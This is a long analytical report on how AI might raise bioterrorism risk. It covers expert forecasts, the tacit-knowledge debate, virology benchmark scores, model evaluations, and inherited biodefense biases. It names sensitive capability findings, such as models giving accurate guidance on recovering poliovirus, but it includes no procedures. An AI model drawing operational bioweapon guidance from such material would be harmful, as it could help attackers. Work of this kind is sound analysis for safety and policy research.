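| Boddie and colleagues, 2015 | 59 | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people | Ten years | Average 57.5 percent |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | 46, plus 22 superforecasters | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | One year | Expert median 0.3 percent |

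These figures don't show that experts became less worried. A chance of 0.3 percent a year is about 3 percent over a decade, a small fraction of the 2015 average, but it refers to a vastly larger event. "Human-caused" can also include a laboratory accident, which the earlier surveys left out. Extremely high answers also raise an average more than a median.

In 2025, the experts also gave a median risk of 1.25 percent for a world in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus. Surprisingly, that is slightly lower than the 1.5 percent they gave for a good exam score, although the exam tests only answers to written questions. Perhaps they thought that a model able to match top virologists would help with many things besides influenza. The medians may also be too imprecise for such a small difference to mean anything.

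Most of the experts expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Someone who learns that the exam was easier for AI than expected could reasonably raise the estimate of the risk, but to less than the 1.5 percent the experts gave for this case. When the experts gave that figure, they were imagining a world in which AI had improved much faster than they expected, and they may have assumed that it would be dangerous in other ways too.

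They were more hopeful about safeguards. Their median estimate of the risk in the influenza scenario fell from 1.25 percent to 0.4 percent if AI companies blocked attempts to get around their models' refusals and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk.

Specialists and generalists gave similar answers in this survey, but not in an earlier forecasting tournament. In that tournament, described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biorisk experts gave more than twice the probability that superforecasters did to a pathogen killing over 1 percent of the world's population within five years. Only seven of the experts completed the tournament's final survey, too few to say much about the whole field.

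### What a record of almost no attacks can check

Booker and colleagues note that none of the attacks Lugar asked about had happened by the time they wrote, and conclude that his experts predicted poorly. That is too harsh on the average answer, which put the chance of a biological attack within five years at 19.7 percent. If that was right and stayed constant, the chance of no attack in four consecutive five-year periods would still be about 42 percent. With an estimate of 85 percent, it would be about 1 in 2,000, so the record rules out the highest estimates but is consistent with most of the others.

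The same is true of the 2015 survey. No attack of the kind it described is publicly known to have followed, but its average estimate of 57.5 percent left a 42.5 percent chance that none would.

Smaller probabilities are much harder to check. If the annual risk of a very deadly epidemic were 0.3 percent, the chance of twenty years without one would be 94 percent. If the risk were five times as high, at 1.5 percent, the chance would still be 74 percent. It would take about 200 years without an event to reject the higher figure with the usual 95 percent confidence, and about 1,000 to reject the lower one. AI models change every few months, so the risk would change before it could be measured. For the Forecasting Research Institute's event, even the number of past cases is disputed, because nobody has settled whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory.

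A count near zero also can't show whether attacks are rarely attempted or usually fail. Ten attempts a year with a 0.0002 chance of success each would produce about one success every 500 years, and so would one attempt every fifty years with a 0.1 chance. But if AI gave every group a 0.1 chance, the first case would rise to about one success a year, while the second would stay the same. Good intelligence about failed attempts would help distinguish the two cases, but most of it is secret.

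Anterola and colleagues say that none of the three terms in their model can be observed for biology. They therefore call its numbers "structured expert priors", meaning organized opinions that no record of attacks can confirm. Homeland Security's estimates had the same limitation. The department reported that a simpler analysis it ran alongside the event tree confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities, but this agreement doesn't show that either method was right about how often terrorists attack.

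Researchers can still test some of the steps. Forecasters overestimated how well novices in the Cambridge laboratory trial would do, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters came closer to the result than biosecurity or virology experts. After seeing the result, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their answers moved closer together. They also expected the likelihood of an outbreak to only double if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. That link between laboratory skill and real attacks is a guess that no laboratory trial can test.

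### Do the same people sit on the panels?

If the same specialists answer every survey, agreement between surveys means little. Measuring the overlap requires complete lists of names, but the Forecasting Research Institute describes its experts only by type, including biosecurity researchers at think tanks and people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Members of the older panels would most likely belong to these groups.

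Some of the same people design and advise these studies. Gary Ackerman, a terrorism researcher, and Gigi Gronvall of the Hopkins center co-wrote the 2015 survey with two others. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti thanks Ackerman, Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon, Jassi Pannu of the Hopkins center, Kevin Esvelt of SecureBio, and Ella Guest, who co-wrote RAND's planning study. Righetti also thanks the Forecasting Research Institute for helping to run a survey, and he advised or reviewed SaferAI's general method.

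Vicki Bier, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin, connects SaferAI with the argument of 2008. SaferAI thanks her as an adviser, and she is on a list of risk specialists that the Department of Homeland Security attached to its reply to the National Academies. Another adviser, John Halstead, had earlier warned that Lugar's survey was probably biased but wrote that it at least suggested the risk was "non-negligible".

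Advising a project differs from answering its survey, and some overlap in people is unavoidable in such a small field. The shared methods are weaker evidence of a biodefense inheritance than the shared names. RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s, and event trees came from reactor safety, so AI researchers could have found both without help from anyone in biodefense.

Overlap matters because averaging doesn't cancel shared errors. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of even 0.2, averaging 46 experts is about as precise as averaging five who are fully independent. Adding more people from the same workshops would hardly help. A panel would gain more from specialists who have never worked together, such as intelligence analysts who have studied groups that considered biological weapons and gave up, and laboratory virologists with no background in security.

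## Do the field's experts agree on how much hands-on skill matters?

Most specialists accept that laboratory experience helps, but they disagree sharply about how far written or spoken advice can replace it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Kathleen Vogel, who have studied earlier weapons programs, argue that tacit knowledge and organization have been the main barriers to biological weapons. Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argue that the tacit knowledge barrier is much weaker than people think, and that AI evaluators who rely on it underestimate the danger. Because a chatbot gives its advice in words, its effect on the risk depends on whether people can explain the hard part of an attack in words.

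### What slowed the weapons programs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, deputy director of the biodefense graduate program at George Mason University, and a colleague interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. Her main example is the Soviet facility at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. The staff had extensive written protocols and samples, yet took five years to achieve production, she writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. They could fill the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and staff took three more years of experiments, and the finished weapon differed from the original. She writes that another facility could not produce the Soviet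 smallpox weapon without similar help.

Experts who were new to weapons work also needed years. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes Vector, a Soviet facility set up in the 1970s. Its staff included leading virologists, who still spent about five years learning the work even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. Veterans of the American program, which began without such teachers, told her they needed about two decades before they felt they knew their agents well enough.

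She attributes these delays to several kinds of tacit knowledge. A scientist may have habits that make an experiment work without being aware of them. A team may have knowledge that no single member has, and lose it when the team breaks up. The way an organization arranges its work can also help or hinder people in learning from each other. Secret programs tend to hinder this learning because their managers organize the work to avoid detection. She adds that skill with one microbe is little help with another, so a group that fails and switches agents largely has to start again.

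Vogel, a professor at Arizona State University, co-wrote *The Anthrax Diaries* with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, so their views are not entirely independent. In an article for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Vogel criticizes people who assess biological threats for concentrating on AI technology. She thinks AI could become a concern for weapons development but that the possibility "remains distant". Analysts could use AI to search publications, purchases and satellite images for signs of a secret program. But AI works with recorded information, so she considers it no use for judging the tacit knowledge involved in weapons work, and of limited use for judging whether a group wants a weapon. An analyst who looks only at what a technology can do may also miss that a group has nobody able to use it.

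The history is good evidence that documents alone were not enough for a large weapons program, but weaker evidence about a small group today. The Soviet and American programs wanted dependable weapons in quantity, while a terrorist might settle for something cruder. A small group today could also ask a chatbot questions, which the staff at Stepnogorsk couldn't do with their protocols. The visiting scientists presumably both explained and demonstrated the work, and a chatbot could replace more of the explaining than the demonstrating. However, if the visitors remained available during the three years of adaptation, the staff still needed experiments even with advice from the weapon's own designers.

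### A rich cult that failed

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the usual example from outside government. It had an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. In 1993 its members sprayed what they believed was anthrax from a Tokyo rooftop and harmed no one. In *Tacit Knowledge*, part of a series for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, Olvera explains that the strain was not dangerous and the group made mistakes at several later stages. Olvera blames the cult's lack of experience with those particular steps and says general scientific training didn't make up for it.

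Aum's failure is stronger evidence that expertise matters than that the expertise must be tacit. Its choice of a harmless strain, for example, seems to have been at least partly due to a lack of information, which a knowledgeable adviser could have supplied in words. Some of its other mistakes may have been similar. The case therefore gives some support to both sides, since Aum failed without experience but might have avoided some errors with better advice.

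A reader of Olvera's essay, who said they had worked with DNA, objected that Aum was freakishly incompetent and that another group might not repeat its mistakes. The reader pointed to the 1984 attack in which followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh gave hundreds of people in Oregon food poisoning. Nobody died, and the attack was far less ambitious than what Aum attempted. It shows that a crude biological attack can work, but it is weak evidence of how hard it would be to make a mass-casualty weapon.

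### The case from RAND

On 31 December 2025, RAND published the opposing argument, Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025). RAND had also published the 2024 planning exercise that found no measurable benefit from chatbots. Brent and McKelvey criticize the safety assessments of AI models on two grounds, which an earlier version of the paper, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), states most plainly. They say assessors wrongly assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, and use benchmarks that overlook how AI can help both novices and people who are already skilled.

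According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a review from the University of Virginia, they first define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily articulate. Once someone has put it into words, it is no longer tacit. They then divide what looks like a single mysterious skill into separate abilities, such as obtaining materials or carrying out a procedure, and ask whether an AI model could give guidance on each.

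Brent and McKelvey devote a chapter to their main example, Anders Breivik, the Norwegian far-right terrorist who bombed Oslo's government district in 2011. With no real scientific training, he taught himself a difficult chemical synthesis from information on the internet, obtained what he needed, and built a working bomb. His notes record that following instructions was not enough, and that he repeatedly had to choose between methods and solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey assert that his work was easily more complex than the laboratory techniques used with animal viruses, which suggests that a determined novice could learn those techniques too.

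They also tested three AI models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that the models gave accurate instructions and guidance in conversations about recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. They want better benchmarks but doubt that these will be enough. In the earlier version, they warned that it might already be too late to introduce them.

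Like Gryphon's red-teaming in 2023, these conversations show what information experts could get from the models, not what a novice could do with it. The staff at Stepnogorsk had roughly the same kind of information, in the form of accurate instructions.

If knowledge stops being tacit as soon as someone expresses it, a model's extensive explanations can show that much laboratory know-how was never tacit in this sense, but not how much unexpressed knowledge remains or whether an attacker could manage without it. To find out, researchers would have to give the explanations to people and watch them work, as in the Cambridge laboratory trial, where very few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI.

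### From a bomb to a virus

Breivik's case shows that a person can carry out complex technical work without a teacher. He also did it without a chatbot, and an AI model might have saved him much of the searching. But Brent and McKelvey chose him because he succeeded, so his case can't show whether one in two people who try this succeed or one in two hundred.

A chemical example may also be a poor guide to biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that biological weapons differ from chemical and nuclear ones because the raw material is alive and unpredictable. Olvera gives the example of contamination. A trace of the wrong chemical usually makes little difference, but a stray microbe can multiply until it takes over a culture. A beginner might see cultures fail for weeks without learning why, and so may improve more slowly, even if each biological technique is simpler than the chemistry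 Breivik learned.

Aum Shinrikyo offers a more direct comparison, because the same group tried both chemical and biological weapons. In 1995 its members made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* Its earlier rooftop anthrax attack harmed nobody. The cult's money and fanaticism don't explain the difference, so the case is some evidence that success with chemistry doesn't carry over to biology. But it is only one group, and its chemists may have been more capable than its biologists.

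The sarin attack also went much less well than the cult had planned. David Manheim, founder of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, told Transformer that the members hadn't worked out where or how to release the sarin. That was largely a failure of planning, and a chatbot might be more useful for planning than for laboratory work. Jasper Götting of SecureBio said in the same article that this operational side of an attack is less well understood, and most evaluations test whether a model can help someone design and produce a pathogen. An argument only about laboratory skill could therefore overlook one way AI might help an attacker.

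The chemical case partly supports Brent and McKelvey, because it makes it unsafe to assume that a lone novice will always fail. But their stronger claim, that the barrier of tacit knowledge should no longer reassure anyone, needs evidence from people working with living material.

### How others have answered

In February 2026, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* welcomed Brent and McKelvey's discussion of tacit knowledge but left open whether AI lowers the barrier or only makes the parts that people can write down "look deceptively easy". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review backed by more than 30 governments, took a middle position the same month. It states that AI systems can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'" and reports that some experts think these systems make weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does.

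Ben Ouagrham-Gormley disputes the kind of argument Brent and McKelvey make, though her article doesn't name them. She objects to analysts who reduce tacit knowledge to a set of tips that better tools could put into words. Some of it becomes explicit when scientists work side by side and talk, she writes, but some passes between them without either noticing. She adds that novices can't judge whether AI advice is correct, and that even flawless advice doesn't give them manual skill or the ability to adapt a method to a new laboratory. Her objection to assessments that cover only the design of an agent also applies to the poliovirus test, because turning an agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each requiring different skills.

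Olvera makes a related argument in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*. If an attack has seven steps and each has a 50 percent chance of working, the whole plan has less than a 1 percent chance, so Olvera argues that help with a few steps leaves the odds extremely low. That is true for a single attempt, but help with two steps can still multiply the overall chance, as in the invented five-step attack, and a government has to worry about many attempts.

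The most detailed reply comes from SecureBio. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argued that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They drew on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to estimate how long a beginner would need to learn each skill.

| Skill | Estimated time to learn |
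| --- | --- |
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognizing common, documented failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to new equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues think the expert judgment in the last rows is a real barrier for novices, but that critics exaggerate the barriers in the first rows. They think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. As evidence that these skills are common, they cite the estimated 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences awarded in the United States in 2022, and the 7,500 students who enter an annual competition to engineer living systems.

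Their distinction explains much of the disagreement, because critics who call laboratory work easy or hard may be talking about different rows of the table. Stepnogorsk's three years of adaptation belong near the bottom, while measuring small amounts of liquid belongs at the top. Olvera treats even that as needing long practice, and writes that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. But 50 attempts might take only a few days, so her figure is compatible with SecureBio's estimate.

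The evidence from students is less convincing, because most of them had teachers, equipped laboratories and colleagues. The central claim, that basic skills are enough for the simplest kind of misuse, is also hard for outsiders to check, since publishing proof could help an attacker. And if enough people have had the skills for decades, a lack of skill can't be the main reason attacks are so rare. Transformer reports that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in these fields each year, and quotes Steph Batalis of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology as saying that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use a biological weapon. In that case, AI would matter mostly for the few people who have the motive but not the training.

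The two sides come closer on automation. Even the most skeptical specialists Olvera interviewed expected AI-guided, general-purpose laboratory robots to eventually make some expertise easier to transfer. Lalitha Sundaram of Cambridge University thinks that people have often overlooked tacit knowledge in weapons production, but that automation and AI-assisted training could make it less of a barrier. Olvera points out that today's automated laboratories are built for particular projects and need experts to adjust them for each new one. The risk may depend more on how quickly that changes than on further gains in the information chatbots can provide.

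### An exam in practical know-how

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test is the best-known attempt to measure hands-on knowledge without a laboratory. Its questions about practical problems often come with an image. A similar question about baking might show a photograph of a collapsed loaf with the baker's notes and list six possible causes and remedies. An experienced baker may recognize the fault at a glance, though no recipe book describes it. According to eWeek's *AI Surpasses Virologists in Lab Tasks, Sparking Bioweapon Safety Concerns*, the test's makers wanted questions that were difficult, important for competent laboratory work, and checked by other experts.

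The experts who averaged 22.1 percent had internet access and answered questions in their own specialties. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models Brent and McKelvey had questioned, scored 33.6 percent in its October 2024 version. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent, beating 94 percent of the experts. The test was unusual at the time because models still had room to improve on it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in June 2025 that models were quickly approaching perfect scores on most public biology benchmarks of this kind.

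Recent models score much higher than o3. SecureBio measured GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54 percent, close to GPT-6 Astra's 56. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* had already reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55 to 61 percent, about the level of teams of top virologists. With 322 questions, a score near 56 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points in either direction, so the small gaps between these models could be due to chance, but the gap between any of them and the average expert is far too large for that.

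A written exam can't test tacit knowledge in the strict sense, although SecureBio calls this one its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". To write a question, a virologist has to put the problem and the answer into words. By Brent and McKelvey's definition, the knowledge is then no longer tacit, and by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account it is only the part that people can make explicit. The exam better fits what Jia and colleagues call "weak tacit knowledge", which is expert judgment that someone could write down but is usually unwritten or hard to find. A high score is good evidence that a model has a lot of this weak tacit knowledge.

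The exam is very different from laboratory work. Virologists average 22 percent on it but can still grow viruses, because the questions were meant to be hard and experts don't need to know every answer to do their jobs. A model that scores 56 percent can't do the physical work. Each question also describes the problem clearly and gives the model the relevant details. At the bench, a novice would have to notice that something was wrong, decide which details mattered and describe them accurately before the model could help.

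Evidence from people using the models supports this caution. Novices in the on-screen study who had AI help scored only about half as high as the latest models do alone. Joe Torres, who worked on the Cambridge trial, told Hindustan Times that the models often quickly gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes the same danger for people without training.

Experts may get more from the models than novices do. SecureBio's scientists found that GPT-5.6 Sol gave them meaningful help with tasks that could have harmful uses, although they had to make up for its limited judgment. Chan and colleagues suggest that experts in neighboring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. Someone with years of experience in another branch of biology might already have the skills at the bottom of SecureBio's table and lack only the specialist facts. The virology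 exam may be a better guide to how much AI could help such a person than to how much it could help the novices who feature in much of the debate.

### One tradition, opposite conclusions

People who study biological weapons produced both the belief that such weapons are easy to make and the best-known evidence against it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces the belief to American intelligence statements of the mid-1980s, which officials and biosecurity experts then repeated. She thinks they borrowed their reasoning from nuclear weapons, where controlling scarce material is a large part of the problem. Biological materials and equipment have many civilian uses and are easier to buy, so analysts concluded that the weapons must be easy to make. The United States ended its program in 1969, and she argues that this left no current weapons scientists to correct them.

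The weapons scientists she interviewed could express both views in a single conversation. Soon after the 2001 anthrax letters, she asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon, and he said it would be easy. She then asked him to describe each stage. At every stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, and by the end he had decided it wasn't so simple. Former American weapons scientists changed their minds in the same way. Her method may have pushed them toward doubt, since almost any job seems harder once someone has listed everything it involves. But their first answers were quick impressions, and officials who ask experts only for a general opinion may get only that kind of answer.

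Today, too, people with biodefense backgrounds are on both sides of the disagreement. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley teaches in a biodefense program and blames exaggerated threat assessments for some costly and ineffective projects after 2001. On the other side, McKelvey co-wrote a 2025 RAND report on hazardous AI capabilities with Thomas Inglesby and Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins center. Gigi Gronvall, also of that center, gave Olvera suggestions on her skeptical essay. A specialist's background in biodefense is therefore a poor guide to their view of tacit knowledge, which makes it harder to argue that the field has a single bias.

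AI developers have built the doubters' argument about hands-on skill into their tests, as OpenAI did with its exams in practical know-how. The difficulty of acquiring this know-how has historically been a reason for reassurance, so a model that passes is a reason for stronger safeguards. Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would object that the exam covers only the know-how that can be put into words, while Brent and McKelvey would say developers should not have relied on this difficulty in the first place.

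The two sides also recommend different policies. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley favors stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, because both can disrupt a secret program even if inspectors find nothing. She would regulate AI only after researchers had observed what scientists can do with it in real laboratories. Brent and McKelvey want developers to build tests around the tasks an attacker would have to complete, and think broader interventions may also be needed. Governments could strengthen inspections and require better tests at the same time, but if they wait for years of laboratory observation, they can't act before the next models arrive.

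## Do inherited framings carry inherited biases?

A framing is the choice of actors, harms and causes that a risk assessment starts from. It carries an inherited bias if one of its assumptions dates from the biodefense boom or earlier, persists without fresh evidence, and pushes conclusions in one direction. Suppose forecasters once added a third to every wind reading because their gauges read low. If they still add a third after buying accurate gauges, their warnings have an inherited bias.

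An inherited assumption is a bias if it makes assessments consistently too alarming or consistently too calm. An assumption that sometimes exaggerates the danger and sometimes hides it makes assessments less accurate but doesn't bias them. A priority isn't a bias just because it is old, either. Evaluators worry about contagious viruses, as planners did in 2001, but such viruses are still dangerous.

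### The charge of threat inflation

Critics accused the biodefense experts of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Milton Leitenberg, a researcher at the University of Maryland, made the charge at greatest length in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005). He wrote that the risk of terrorists using biological agents had been "systematically and deliberately exaggerated". The Army War College published the monograph, and Douglas Lovelace, who ran the college's research institute, wrote in the foreword that the government had appropriated almost $30 billion in four years with virtually no analysis of the threat.

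Leitenberg objected in part that officials had begun to call the whole subject "bioterrorism", which made it easy to credit terrorists with abilities that only states had shown. He also noted that malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS together killed about five million people a year, while biological terrorism had killed almost nobody.

Leitenberg looked most closely at Atlantic Storm, an exercise that Tara O'Toole's Center for Biosecurity ran in January 2005. In the script, a splinter group of al-Qaeda obtains smallpox from a former Soviet weapons facility, grows it in a small disguised brewery in Austria and attacks six cities. Leitenberg replied that the real al-Qaeda had one member with a bachelor's degree in biology, who had been under arrest since 2001, and a better-trained helper who refused to do laboratory work. Ken Alibek, once a deputy director of the Soviet program, said that even his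 program had not made smallpox in the form the script described. The former officials who played presidents and prime ministers never heard the assumptions about how the terrorists had made their weapon. Two European advisers had suggested an exercise on pandemic influenza instead, but the organizers turned them down.

O'Toole defended the script by citing a secret Defense Department project from the late 1990s. She said about four people, only one with any training in biology, had made a harmless stand-in for anthrax with equipment bought online. According to Leitenberg, the team on site had eight to ten members, many with postgraduate degrees, and four or five weapons specialists checked its work down to the decimal points. The department wanted to learn what traces such a workshop would leave, so it needed the team to succeed. An uplift trial run this way would show almost nothing about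 what novices can do.

The historian Susan Wright argued that new biodefense centers made the threat of bioterrorism seem larger, without anyone lying, by holding conferences, running simulations and publishing papers. Her *Terrorists and biological weapons* reports that the health department's funding for countering bioterrorism rose from $15.9 million in fiscal year 1998 to $173.1 million the next year, including $1 million for the Hopkins center. Almost a thousand people attended that center's opening conference in February 1999.

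Wright contrasts the alarm with a study of 269 claimed cases involving biological agents in the twentieth century. The study substantiated only 27 in which a terrorist organization had even expressed interest in them. Five of these involved use or attempted use, and only one, the food poisoning in Oregon, was known to have hurt anyone.

Brian Jenkins, a terrorism specialist at RAND, made some of the sharpest early criticisms. He argued in 1999 that analysts started with the country's vulnerabilities, which are infinite, imagined the worst case for each, and ended up treating it as imminent. He also suspected that terrorists might be talking about these weapons because Americans were. A letter from April 1999, which a reporter later found on an al-Qaeda computer, supports that suspicion. In it, Osama bin Laden's deputy wrote that the group had noticed biological and chemical weapons only when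 "the enemy drew our attention to them". Exaggerating the risk may therefore have slightly increased it.

### How the experts defended themselves

Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, pointed out that Aum Shinrikyo had used biological weapons, which had "fortunately" failed. The case is good evidence both for Clarke's conclusion that terrorists wanted such weapons and for Leitenberg's that the weapons were hard to make.

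Gerald Epstein, a security specialist, told Congress in February 2005 that the direction of biotechnology mattered more than terrorists' current skills, because defenses take years to build and biotechnology would "inevitably" bring weapons within terrorists' reach. That is a sensible reason to start work on a vaccine early, but he gave no date, so nothing that happened could prove him wrong. Senate majority leader Bill Frist had said in January 2005 that an attack was inevitable within ten years, and no attack of the kind he feared occurred.

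Michael Osterholm, speaking for a microbiologists' professional society with some 42,000 members, made a different argument to senators in 1998. He assured them that none of the new capacity would be "inactive or wasted", because doctors and laboratories also need it for ordinary outbreaks. This argument justified the spending without establishing that the threat was large. It also weakens a criticism Leitenberg made in a newspaper article, *Bioterrorism, hyped* (2006), that the government had used most of its money to prepare for the wrong contingency when it should have worried about pandemic influenza. Covid-19 supports his view of natural pandemics, but most civilian biodefense money went to programs that were also useful against them.

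The experts could also point to three biological programs that governments had underestimated before the United States overestimated Iraq's in 2003. Western governments learned only between 1989 and 1992 that the Soviet Union had secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. United Nations inspectors confirmed Iraq's program in 1995, two decades after it began. Even Leitenberg concluded that al-Qaeda's efforts had been more advanced than the United States realized before it invaded Afghanistan.

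The 2001 anthrax letters also gave each side some evidence. On October 11 of that year, Spencer and Scardaville (2001), in *Understanding the Bioterrorist Threat*, warned that terrorists might soon use biological agents to kill more people than had died on September 11. Someone had already mailed the anthrax by then, but the letters killed far fewer people than Spencer and Scardaville feared.

Leitenberg makes a good case that the exaggeration was systematic, but a much weaker one that it was deliberate. He reports that some people admitted exaggerating and thought it necessary to get money for defenses. He doesn't show that O'Toole and her colleagues disbelieved their own scripts, and they later corrected an assumption from one of them. In Dark Winter, each smallpox patient infected ten others. Atlantic Storm used three for the first round and one new case for every four patients in the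 next. A member of the center was still defending the old figure in the spring of 2004, so the correction took more than two years, but the center did change an alarming assumption.

### Five possible biases

Of five assumptions and habits that critics might call inherited biases, the focus on technology over organization and intent comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

| Candidate | Does it go back to biodefense? | Have people kept it without fresh evidence? | Does it push one way? |
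| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case ranking | Yes, but it has other sources too | Partly | Mostly toward alarm |
| Outside novices over insiders and states | Partly | Partly | No |
| Technology over organization and intent | Yes | Largely, until about 2025 | Toward alarm |
| Secrecy that blocks outside checking | Partly | Developers have new reasons for it | No |
| Experts whose funding depends on the threat | Yes | The incentive remains | Probably toward alarm |

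### Worst-case ranking

In 1999, Jenkins described how biodefense ranked threats by their worst case, and the Hopkins center's 2025 list of AI capabilities puts pandemics first without estimating how likely they are. AI companies also avoid probabilities. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe". A company that hasn't said what probability of harm it would accept can't show that it has weighed likelihood against severity.

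But the companies and their advisers could have reached this position without biodefense. Effective altruists concentrate on global catastrophes for their own philosophical reasons. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI argue that airlines and nuclear plants became safer by learning from accidents, but that nobody can learn this way from a global or irreversible disaster. Covid-19 also provided new evidence of how much harm a pandemic can do, though little evidence of how likely a deliberate one is.

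Leitenberg's alternative, comparing yearly deaths, also has a weakness. Ordinary influenza was killing about 36,000 Americans a year in 2005, which would not by itself have justified alarm about a pandemic. Leitenberg was alarmed because the pandemic of 1918 and 1919 had killed tens of millions. He was therefore willing to plan for an unusually deadly year if there had been one before. That rule is reasonable for influenza, which caused three pandemics in the twentieth century, but it gives no warning of new dangers.

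### Novices, insiders and states

If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the only fatal attack of the period came from an insider. In 2005, Leitenberg left the unknown mailer out of his judgments about terrorist groups, because help from the American biodefense program would change the implications "entirely". Yet most uplift trials since 2023 have recruited people with little or no biological training. Biodefense exercises also featured outside terrorists, so evaluators may have copied their choice of attacker from those exercises.

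They also have a newer reason to study novices. A chatbot can teach novices more than it can teach experts, and there are far more novices. Whether that makes novices the larger danger depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose ten hostile insiders each have a 1 in 100 chance of carrying out an attack, and 10,000 hostile novices each have a 1 in a million chance. The expected number of attacks is 0.1 from the insiders and 0.01 from the novices. AI would have to make the novices ten times as likely to succeed for the two numbers to be equal.

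Some assessors consider skilled actors as well as novices. OpenAI's Critical level covers help for experts. One biosecurity specialist quoted in *Anonymous answers*, a collection of interviews by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, worried about both lone attackers and states that could use AI to improve existing programs. Testing only novices may exaggerate the danger, because it ignores how few of them want to attack anyone, or understate it, because it leaves out the people best able to use the help.

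### Technology before organization and intent

When Jenkins complained about vulnerabilities, he was also complaining that analysts neglected what terrorists wanted. Twenty-five years later, four biosecurity specialists made a similar criticism of AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that chatbots could not account for the social, political and organizational setting in which people decide to build and use a weapon, and warned that the debate about AI could make experts lose sight of it too. They argued that if the work were simple, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded.

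In a September 2026 article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the journalist and terrorism analyst Peter Bergen writes that the Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, but produced only crude chlorine bombs and weak mustard gas. Its predecessor, al-Qaeda in Iraq, also set off chlorine bombs, and a CIA officer who worked against them said that the blast, not the chlorine, killed people. Terrorists also have easier ways to kill. In 2016, a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub, almost ten times as many as the anthrax letters did.

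An AI evaluation tests a model, so even a perfect score for biological knowledge doesn't show how many people want to use that knowledge or could keep a group together for the years it might take. Evaluators who treat the score as a measure of danger will usually overestimate the danger, because they have left out most of the ways an attack can fail. The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment did assign probabilities to terrorists' choices, though badly, while many early AI evaluations left them out.

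Inheritance may not be the main reason for the omission. A company tests its model because the model is what it has, and would probably do so even if biodefense had never existed. The assumption is also weakening. The Cambridge trial tested whether people could do the laboratory work, and SaferAI's newer risk models include the number of attempts. Bergen reports that a Cambridge researcher interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. None of that work involved biological weapons, but assessors can no longer assume that terrorists will ignore AI.

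### Secrecy

The biodefense program kept much of its research from outside reviewers. Leitenberg complained that the new advisory board on dual-use research would have no authority over classified projects, where he expected the hardest cases. He also found that the Defense Department had never carried out its own treaty review of the secret project O'Toole cited. Few people could challenge her account of the project because its details were secret.

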